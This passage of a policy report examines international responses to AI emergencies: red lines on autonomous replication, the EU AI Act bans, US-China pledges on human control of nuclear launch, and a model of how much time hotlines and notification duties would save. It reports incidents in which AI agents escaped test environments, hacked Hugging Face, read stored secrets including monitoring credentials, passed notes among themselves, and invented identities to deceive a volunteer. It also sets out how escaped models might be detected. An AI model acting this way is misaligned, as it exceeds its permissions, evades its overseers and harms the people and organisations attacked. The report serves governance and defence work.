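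The absence of the two largest AI powers is the main reason to doubt that a binding agreement is near. The campaign's website lists US Vice President Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition at APEC to global regulation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how far apart Washington and Beijing were by July. On 24 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which in effect moves the deadline to late 2027 (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

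The technical work has also moved slowly. A closed session at the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025 explored how diplomats could set measurable and enforceable thresholds for red lines. A parallel session dealt with incidents. The Future Society argues that the two topics belong together because records of real incidents show where a red line should be set and whether anyone has crossed it.

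The campaign's organisers report that the same six areas came up at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The same campaign convened all the workshops, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. People can also agree that AI should not help anyone build a chemical weapon and still disagree about how much help is too much. The organisers have not reported an agreed threshold in any of the six areas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may be the first to reach one, in its own field, because in March 2026 it published the start of a list of ways that AI could help people misuse chemistry.

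### The EU's binding list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, several of them with exceptions:

- manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting crimes from personality or profiling alone;
- collecting face images in bulk to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools;
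- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, politics or sexuality;
- live biometric identification by police in public places.

The regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk rules in 2026 also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

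Almost all of the EU AI Act's bans concern what people do with AI or design it to do. None covers a model that escapes or copies itself, and the Act leaves such dangers to the risk-management duties of the largest developers. The Act also excludes military and national security uses. Its bans barely overlap with the Beijing list, so they would rarely cover an AI emergency.

The list still shows the work a red line requires. Lawmakers defined each practice and its exceptions, assigned enforcement to particular authorities and set the penalty. The European Commission then published well over a hundred pages of guidance on what the bans mean. These practices were fairly familiar, and defining "power seeking" would surely take longer. Even with a definition, a fine would come too late in an emergency, because it follows an investigation that can last months.

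### Turning one line into a trigger

Autonomous replication is the best red line to examine in detail, because it appears in both the Beijing statement and the Global Call's examples, and because an escaped model that keeps copying itself leaves little time to respond. The scientists' wording would not help a duty officer much, because it doesn't specify what counts as a copy, who is looking for copies, how many matter or what to do on finding one.

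It helps to write two versions of the declaration, one for when a model becomes able to replicate itself and one for when a model actually does. The details below are illustrative.

| | Warning: a model could replicate | Emergency: a copy has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Test | In a sealed imitation of the internet, the model tries to obtain its own weights, get servers, start a copy and keep it running | Somebody finds the weights on machines that are not on the developer's list of authorised sites |
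| Who watches | The developer and an outside evaluator | The developer's security staff and cloud companies |
| Threshold | The model completes the whole chain unaided in 5% of attempts | One copy |
| Consequence | Training and testing go offline, and the developer tells its government within a day | The developer cuts the original model off from the internet and tells its government within an hour; governments warn each other; cloud companies disconnect the copy |

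The 5% threshold is hard to apply. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so 20 straight failures are weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. An evaluator needs 59 straight failures to bring that probability below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049), and each attempt may take hours and a lot of computing power. The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can, which is why the red line on deception matters here.

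One copy is a low threshold for the emergency version, but waiting for more would be risky. If every copy could make another in six hours, one would become 16 after a day and 256 after two. Shortages of money and suitable servers would slow this down, but officials could not count on that. Some alarms would be false, such as when an engineer had put a file in the wrong account. The developer could clear those up quickly, and a needless disconnection would do little harm.

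Monitoring is the weakest part. Developers are best placed to do it, because a frontier model's weights are a very large file and moving them out of the company's network should be noticeable. Cloud companies can see who is paying for their specialised chips, but usually not what the customer is running on them. A developer could send cloud companies a hash, a short code computed from the weights, to compare with files on their machines. This would find only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different code. The Beijing line also covers new systems of similar ability, which a hash could not identify.

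Models with published weights need a different test, because anyone may download them and no list of authorised sites exists. The test could be whether a copy is on a machine without the machine owner's consent. That would catch an agent that spreads by hacking but miss one that rents its own servers. Requiring human approval, as both campaigns' wording does, does not help much either, because the approver might be a criminal telling an agent to spread.

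Models are closer to the warning version on some parts of the chain than on others. The Global Call cites a forecast from a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation that AIs might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. Evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute have mostly tested the parts separately. By 2025 the best models could do many of them in simplified conditions, including renting servers and taking weights from a poorly protected machine. They did worse at passing identity checks and keeping copies running when somebody tried to remove them.

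Models have become much better at hacking since then. The OpenAI agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 showed that the first part of an escape is possible against real defences, although none of them copied its own weights. It would be prudent to assume that the strongest models are near the warning line and that some may be over it.

### Whether a line helps without verification

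The argument for a shared line is that governments then don't have to debate during an emergency whether the event is serious. The International Health Regulations already settle this question for smallpox. If two governments have declared a self-copying model intolerable, the one that finds a copy does not have to persuade the other that it matters.

But governments in a crisis often disagree about what happened, and a red line doesn't settle that. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union and the United States had both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so they already agreed that making such a weapon was forbidden. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, the United States suspected a weapons accident, and the two sides argued until President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility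 in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have settled the matter. The Global Call cites it as proof that rivals can agree on red lines, and they did sign it. The Global Call also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a better precedent because its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

Whether a red-line declaration saves time in an emergency depends on who can tell that the line has been crossed. Any competent laboratory can confirm smallpox, and a country that finds an escaped model on its own servers likewise has the evidence in hand and can give the other side an address to check. In that case, a shared line would spare governments a debate about how serious the event is, even without a treaty or inspectors. When the line concerns a model's abilities, only the developer and the evaluators it admits can tell whether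 the model has crossed it. Without verification, a declaration of that kind saves no time, and might delay the response if officials assume that somebody is checking.

Verifying an ability is the hard part, because Wilkinson and colleagues see little chance that the United States or China would accept an enforceable agreement now. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can limit the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, evaluators could test a model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights, but they would have to trust that it was the same model the company was using.

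Wilkinson and colleagues recommend putting agreed red lines into the treaty texts that states draft before a crisis. Lines about visible events would be the easiest to include, and governments could adopt them sooner as a short list attached to a hotline. But they should not use the existing lists unchanged, because neither the five Beijing lines nor the Global Call's examples include the theft of a model's weights by people, which Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately. An officer relying on either list alone could read that criminals had stolen a frontier model and find that the theft crossed no listed line.

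## The 2024 US–China dialogue and human control of nuclear launch

The United States and China have publicly accepted one limit on AI: people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which software could otherwise make in seconds. President Biden and President Xi announced it in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after official talks on AI in Geneva had produced no agreement.

### The talks in Geneva

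At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to work on AI risks. US and Chinese delegations then met for a day on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with them, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*.

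The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the agencies on each side. The US delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation was broader, with officials from the ministries of foreign affairs, science, and industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the Geneva talks were unlikely to settle anything about weapons.

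In public the two governments described similar aims. The American statement called for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and a Chinese embassy spokesman told IT Brew, for *The US, China, and the great AI race* (2024), that China wanted it "safe, reliable, controllable". But at the meeting, US officials raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Two years later, four people who attended told a newspaper, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that the Chinese side had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls on chips. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no decisions and no joint statement.

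Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later gave two reasons why the talks did not lead further. Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap, and they thought extreme risks mattered less to China, which was concentrating on using AI in its industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested as it claimed. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found its approach "far more laissez-faire". These are the recollections of American officials, and Chinese officials would probably put more of the blame on the chip controls.

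### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes in Lima, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit, when Biden had two months left in office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ..." China's English account has the same sentence, with "two presidents" in place of "two leaders". The two governments' wording was closer than in September 2026, when they could not use the same name for the technology their incident channel covers.

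A second sentence, about military AI in general, is much weaker. In it, the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", which either government could easily claim to be doing already.

The agreement consists of two parallel summaries of a conversation. It is unsigned and does not legally bind either country. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that it was the first such statement by the two countries. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he described a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

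The agreement marked a shift in China's position. Twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American pledge on human control. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul, but China did not. Among many other things, the document called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan referred the question to Beijing, which has not explained. The narrower wording may have helped, since a single sentence agreed with one other country committed China to much less than the Seoul document would have.

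### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in nuclear command and control. The full chain also includes the satellites and radars that detect a launch, the computers that assess their data, the officers who advise the leader, and the links that carry an order to the missile crews. Press reports, including the 2026 account of the Geneva talks, often describe the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much larger promise.

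The Lima statement leaves out early warning, where the best-known nuclear false alarm occurred. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Petrov could not launch missiles himself. His job was to judge the warning, and under the Lima statement a government could give that job to software. A human leader would still decide whether to fire, but might do so because of a false alarm that the software had reported with high confidence.

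The statement also does not cover AI advice to commanders. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, argued that AI should help leaders get information faster but must never decide for them. That is consistent with the Lima statement, but a leader with little time may simply accept what the system recommends. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew chose to shoot it down, killing both airmen, but they were relying on the system's information and had about a minute to decide.

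Conventional forces could also start a nuclear crisis. If an autonomous drone damaged a missile base or a warning satellite, the other side might think an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Only the "prudent and responsible" sentence applies to such a drone, and it does not prohibit anything.

Finally, neither government can verify that the other keeps humans in control of launch decisions. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't see what software is running in a command bunker, and the statement provides for no inspections or exchange of information. A government could also comply in peacetime and install different software during a war. Even if China complied, it would have trouble proving to the United States that its launch procedures still require a person.

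### What other nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France had all made pledges before Lima, and the wording of the joint one reaches further along the chain.

| Who | When | Pledge | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | To keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | The weapons as a whole |
| United States, Britain and France | July 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning and advice, the decision, and the launch order |
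| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same, and decisions to stop using nuclear weapons |
| United States and China | November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision |
| Russia | – | No matching pledge on AI | – |

The joint pledge that the three Western powers presented at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty differs from the Lima statement mainly in the word "informing". Petrov's judgement informed a possible decision to launch, so the three powers have promised to keep people involved in work like his. The pledge still allows AI in the warning system as long as people are involved, and it is no easier to verify than the Lima statement.

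Getting other countries to adopt the same language has been difficult. The United States included the nuclear pledge in its February 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out.

Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. President Putin approved the current version, which does not mention AI, three days after the Lima meeting. Russia also has Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders. As former Soviet officers have described it, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. Perimeter might satisfy the Lima wording because people make the final decision, even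 though almost all of the crew's information would come from machines.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of any of these systems that use AI, and encouraged them to publish policies confirming that they do so. The United States and Russia voted against, and none of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises voted in favour.

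Nuclear powers generally dislike it when other states use the General Assembly to tell them how to run their arsenals, and this text covered entire command systems. That may explain the vote, even though the United States had already promised something similar. The vote is therefore poor evidence that any nuclear power plans to automate a launch. It does suggest that these states prefer promises they have worded themselves, which makes the joint US–China sentence from Lima more unusual.

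### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi may have made a broader promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent described it to CNBC as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and argued that American companies needed to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models.

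No other official account confirms this.

| Account | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Humans "always" involved in military decisions that AI makes; no autonomy in "major military actions" |
| Trump on NBC, 19 November, as BigGo Finance reported it | Agreement on "minimum guardrails", with no definition |
| White House release, 19 November | Publicity for a Fox News interview with Trump, not a joint text |
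| Chinese account, 19 November | Xi's call to keep AI under human control; nothing about military use |

The Chinese account is the most important of these because it could have confirmed the agreement. Xinhua attributes the line about human control to Xi alone, although it reports the planned action plan as a joint decision. Xi had been asking for human control of AI for months, so Chinese officials had a reason to publicise a military understanding if they considered one settled. They may have regarded Bessent's version as a summary of Xi's general remark. Alternatively, the two leaders may have agreed aloud without telling their staff to write it down.

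Bessent touched on human judgement in a New York speech before the summit. But his agenda for Shenzhen included no military item in a Chinese-language report of the speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the wording is loose. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" actions, and many military decisions meet the first threshold but not the second. Countries could also disagree about what is major. If a drone swarm sank a patrol boat, the country that owned the boat might consider the attack major even if the attacker did not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in the morning is involved in the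 strikes that follow, even if no one looks at the targets again. The Lima promise covers fewer weapons, but it gives humans a stronger role, and both governments published it.

If it holds, the Shenzhen understanding has the clear benefit of showing the Trump administration's support for the Lima principle. A nuclear strike is a major military operation by any definition, so Bessent's statement amounts to an endorsement of that principle. In 2024, Sullivan had received no assurance that Trump would keep the Lima commitment.

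### A human step in a decision that lasts minutes

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Detecting and confirming a launch takes several minutes, and any order to launch in return has to reach the crews before the incoming missiles land. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

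A promise of human control shortens none of the six steps in an emergency response, and it makes choosing a response slower than it could be, since software could in principle decide in seconds. The delay is deliberate because those minutes are the last chance to notice that a warning is false. If the warning is real, a country may lose some of its land-based missiles in that time, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate.

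Requiring a human to decide on a nuclear launch does not slow the response to an AI emergency, because engineers can disconnect an escaped model without waiting for a launch decision. The danger is that an AI incident might look like an attack, for example if a runaway agent disabled a warning satellite during a crisis. In that case, the requirement would give officers some time to ask whether there was another explanation.

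Human control of nuclear launch would give leaders very little time to consult a rival. Johnson's 1967 hotline message about the USS *Liberty* went out more than two hours after the attack began. Officials might work faster today, but a leader with six minutes to decide could hardly write a question to a rival, wait for a translation and read the answer. Keeping a person in the decision would help more if governments also gave that person more time by not planning to launch on a warning alone.

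China may be moving the other way. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive, despite its longstanding policy of never using nuclear weapons first. China also has more missiles to protect. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, cites an estimate that the Chinese stockpile grew from 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 by January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile. A country that plans to launch on warning has to decide in minutes, rather than the hours it could take if it waited to absorb an attack before retaliating, so it is more tempted to let software help.

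The Shenzhen understanding could slow some useful responses. For decades, warships have had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too late. Military networks also need defences that immediately block intruders, including AI agents. If the understanding covers only "major" operations, these systems can keep working as they do. If it covers "any military decisions", as Bessent also put it, someone would have to approve each action, and a fast attack would be over before they could. A written text should exempt these defences by name.

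### Restatement or precedent

One can easily argue that Lima changed nothing, because the two sides gave up almost nothing by promising not to do something that neither intends to do, and neither can verify the other's promise. American policy already required more than the Lima sentence does, and a national security memorandum issued a month earlier had prohibited using AI to get around the existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress added a similar principle to the annual defence act, that a president's nuclear orders should require positive human action. The Chinese Communist Party keeps very tight control of nuclear weapons and would be unlikely to hand the decision to a machine. Sullivan also saw no imminent risk.

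This argument is right about what the two countries would have done, but it overlooks how hard the promise was to obtain. If restating existing policy had no downside for China, Beijing could have done it when Dean asked in May, or in Seoul in September. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the two accounts of the Lima meeting, identifies the nuclear sentence as the one notable development on the American side. Chinese officers and officials can now also cite a public standard if anyone proposes automating a launch, which may be useful in a system where subordinates rarely contradict the leadership.

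Sullivan calls Lima "a breaking of the seal" that proved the two countries could agree on something about AI. Later events give this limited support. Official talks did not resume for another 22 months, and alarm over Mythos probably did more than Lima to restart them. The September 2026 incident channel seems unlikely to have resulted from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

Lima has been more influential as a model for how to reach an agreement. In May 2026 people in the AI industry were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks rather than a single sweeping agreement, and two of them gave the nuclear statement as the example. Both later agreements fit that advice. The channel covers one kind of message, and Bessent's version of Shenzhen covers one feature of military decisions. But a short statement by two leaders creates no office or procedure. Nobody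 in Washington or Beijing had the job of following up the Lima sentence after November 2024, and nobody publicly has that job for Shenzhen.

The next step would be for China to accept the word "informing", which the Western pledges have included since 2022. This would extend the promise to early warning and advice, including work like Petrov's, without requiring Washington to change its policy. China has not accepted that wording before, so its agreement would be much better evidence for Sullivan's claim than anything that has happened since Lima.

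## How much time each arrangement would save

The hours that a hotline or a reporting deadline could save matter only if an AI emergency unfolds slowly enough for responders to use them. Before 2026 there was little evidence on how quickly such emergencies unfold. Since then, AI agents have attacked real systems without their operators' approval, and some of the organisations involved have published the times of events to the minute.

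### How fast the agents of 2026 moved

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a hacking test. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report, except the time of the agents' last action, which is from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | The agents reach the internet |
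| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, early | They have administrator-level control of several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Their last action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test runs |
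| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version of the model family |

The agents went from one server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They carried out roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, about 160 an hour. The attack took place over a single weekend, according to SiliconANGLE, and OpenAI's alert came on the following Sunday. Hugging Face stopped the agents about 46 hours after their first command and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own AI tools with much of the detection.

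OpenAI took eleven and a half days from 8 July to notice, and another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. They solved one of the test's challenges three minutes before staff began the shutdown.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. The monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents passing notes to each other and getting onto the internet.

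Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The agents were active from 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July, when data began leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute could act that quickly because it owned the machines and needed nobody's permission.

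Laboratory tests point to faster attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had their safeguards switched off, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching, so a real company would probably hold out longer. But AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for an easier AISI network. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a narrower task that might take an expert 12 hours, according to Digital Today.

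Agents can do serious damage in hours, while their operators have taken days to notice. There is less evidence about the emergency that worries people most, in which an agent copies its own weights from country to country, and no agent in these incidents did that.

### What the exercises add

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response, and officials also lacked one when they rehearsed a response in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the players spent their time debating what they were facing. They also wanted international help but found negotiations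 too slow.

American players reached a similar conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises on a "robot insurgency" in which players act as a committee of the US National Security Council. One of the players' three priorities was a detailed response plan made before the crisis. Another was rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence, which would help in agreeing on the facts.

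These exercises are good evidence about which steps get delayed, but almost no evidence about how long the delays would last in a real government. RAND had run 52 sessions of its AI crisis games by the time Rich Girven described them, and each lasted two hours, however long the imagined crisis.

### One Saturday night on two clocks

Suppose that at 10 p.m. on a Saturday in December, an AI company in San Francisco finds that an agent it can no longer control is running on rented servers in several countries, including the United States and China. It is 1 a.m. on Sunday in Washington and 2 p.m. in Beijing. The agent can copy itself, so shutting down the American servers does little good while the Chinese ones keep running. The response time is therefore measured until engineers in China disconnect the servers there.

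The scenario goes beyond July's events, but not implausibly far. According to an update to OpenAI's disclosure (2026), the agents used Hugging Face's systems and four accounts on four other services, using one of those accounts as a relay.

The first clock runs in the world of December 2026, where no American law makes the company call the federal government and the incident channel with Beijing is not known to be open. On the second clock all of these exist:

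- an agreed list of triggers;
- a one-hour duty to notify a federal office that answers at night;
- a duty on each government to warn the other;
- an incident channel with staff at both ends and a standard form;
- a commitment by each government to check reported servers within 12 hours and disconnect them if the report is right.

The table gives the length of each step in hours. Numbers marked "sourced" come from a real event or rule, though often from a different kind of case. Numbers marked "assumed" are judgements.

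| Step | Without, fast | Without, slow | With, fast | With, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | 0.25, sourced | 276, sourced | 0.25, sourced | 276, sourced |
| 2. Recognise as serious | 1, sourced | 6, sourced | 0.5, sourced | 1, assumed |
| 3. Tell own government | 2, assumed | 24, assumed | 0.5, assumed | 1, sourced |
| 4. Tell other governments | 2, assumed | 24, sourced | 1, assumed | 2, assumed |
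| 5. Agree on the facts and choose a response | 6, assumed | 72, assumed | 2, assumed | 12, assumed |
| 6. Act | 1, assumed | 7, sourced | 1, assumed | 7, sourced |
| **Steps 2 to 6** | **12** | **133** | **5** | **23** |
| **All six steps** | **12.25** | **409** | **5.25** | **299** |

Both detection times are OpenAI's, the 15-minute alert in September and the eleven and a half days in July. The fast recognition time is AISI's one hour, and the slow one is OpenAI's five and a half hours in July, rounded up. A trigger list could cut recognition to 30 minutes, the time OpenAI's August rule gives staff to show that an alert is false.

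A company takes two hours to tell the US government if one of its staff has the right official's mobile number, and about a day if its lawyers want to wait for office hours. The one-hour deadline is taken from China's rule for critical infrastructure. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would save no time here, even if the report went to a federal office, because a company that waits for office hours already calls within a day.

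The estimate of 24 hours to reach Beijing is based on the 2009 confrontation at sea, when officials talked about a day after the first unanswered call. It allows 12 hours for Washington to decide whether to warn a rival and 12 for getting through. The even split is an assumption, although China's foreign ministry did take 12 hours to answer in 2001. The existing defence line would be little help on a Sunday, because callers should normally give 48 hours' notice. A duty to warn within the 72 hours that the health regulations allow would not help either, because that is three times as long as the whole slow response with the arrangements in place.

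No published source gives a figure for the fifth step, the longest after detection. The slow estimate allows a day for the two sides to agree on the facts and two days to choose a response. The Chinese government could build on its emergency management system, which has had a unified framework since the early 2000s. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes that framework as a foundation for handling AI. But the system would have to get a technical warning from a foreign rival to engineers on a Sunday afternoon.

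The seven hours for acting run from OpenAI's first move to stop the July runs to its deletion of an administrator account the agents had created. The arrangements don't change this step, and OpenAI's 35-second halt can't reach rented servers.

### What each arrangement saves

When the steps run one after another, the savings can be added together. The last column shows how long the slow response would take after detection if governments adopted only the arrangement in that row.

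| Arrangement | Hours saved, fast | Hours saved, slow | Slow response with only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | 0.5 | 5 | 128 |
| Company's duty to notify | 1.5 | 23 | 110 |
| State's duty to notify | 0.5 | 11 | 122 |
| Incident channel | 2.5 | 23 | 110 |
| If-then commitment | 2 | 48 | 85 |
| Red line, added to a trigger list | 0 | 0 | – |
| Human control of nuclear launch | 0 | 0 | 133 |
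| **All together** | **7** | **110** | **23** |

The incident channel saves 11 hours in the slow case by getting the warning through faster, and its standard form halves the day spent agreeing on the facts. The state's duty saves the other 11 hours in telling Beijing by removing the argument in Washington about whether to call. The if-then commitment saves the most time in the slow case because both governments have already chosen a response, which would otherwise take two days. A red line on self-copying and the trigger list lead to the same judgment about whether the event is serious, so having both saves no extra time.

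These figures would be smaller if people did some of the work at the same time. An American company should try calling the Chinese cloud provider directly while its own government is still deciding whom to call. The provider might disconnect the servers on its own authority, which would eliminate most of the 133 hours without any agreement between governments.

### Detection limits the total

Once all the arrangements are in place, the response can't be shorter than its longest remaining step. In the slow case, agreeing on the facts takes 12 of the 23 hours after detection. A channel that carried messages instantly could save at most one more hour, so it makes more sense to invest in engineers who can check a server quickly than in a faster channel.

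The effect is much stronger when detection is slow. The company then spends 276 of the 299 hours, or 92%, unaware that anything is wrong. Halving the detection time would save 138 hours, more than all the arrangements together. A company can also install real-time monitoring without asking another government, and AISI says it is doing so.

### When the saved hours matter

A shorter response helps most if it arrives before the harm becomes irreversible. If that point comes H hours after the start, the arrangements change the outcome only when

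T(with) < H < T(without)

where T is the whole response time, including detection. Outside that range, the response is either in time anyway or too late anyway, though a faster one may still reduce the damage.

Nobody knows H for a runaway agent, so the table uses four values to give a sense of the range. The shortest, 5 hours 18 minutes, is the time of the fastest run through AISI's network. The second, 13 hours, is how long the July agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers. The third, two days, is how long one copy would take to become 256 if the number doubled every six hours. The fourth is simply a week. Each cell gives the result without the arrangements first, then the result with them.

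| Time to detect | H = 5 h 18 min | H = 13 hours | H = 2 days | H = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Never in time → fast case only | Fast case only → fast case only | **Fast case only → always in time** | Always → always |
| 3 days (AISI, July) | Never → never | Never → never | Never → never | **Fast case only → always in time** |
| 11.5 days (OpenAI, July) | Never → never | Never → never | Never → never | Never → never |

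The arrangements change the result in three of the twelve cells, and one of those is doubtful. With the shortest H, the fast response takes 5 hours 15 minutes and finishes with three minutes to spare, a meaningless margin because most of the numbers behind it are guesses. The result is firmer for an emergency that the company detects within minutes and that stays reversible for a day or two. There the arrangements cut the slow response from five and a half days to one, which is fast enough.

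In that emergency, no single arrangement is enough. Even the if-then commitment leaves the slow response at 85 hours, and the best pair leaves it at 62. Getting it under two days takes the company's duty, the channel and the if-then commitment together, which cut it to 39 hours. This is a problem for governments that like to start with one small step, because each step can look useless until the others exist.

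H may also be getting shorter. AISI cites results implying that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. An agent that can work alone for longer needs to stop less often for human help, though task length doesn't measure speed.

### What happens when the arrangements fail

The calculation so far assumes that everyone keeps their promises. The next table changes one condition at a time, with all the arrangements nominally in place. Each range shows the time since detection, from the fast case to the slow case.

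| What goes wrong | Response time | Under two days? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 to 23 hours | Yes |
| Nobody in Beijing reads the warning until 9 a.m. on Monday | 22 to 38 hours | Yes |
| The company takes 24 hours to report | 28.5 to 46 hours | Yes |
| The two governments dispute the trigger | 7.5 to 76 hours | Fast case only |
| Beijing ignores the warning for three days | 76.5 to 94 hours | No |
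| The company takes 29 days to report | About 30 days | No |

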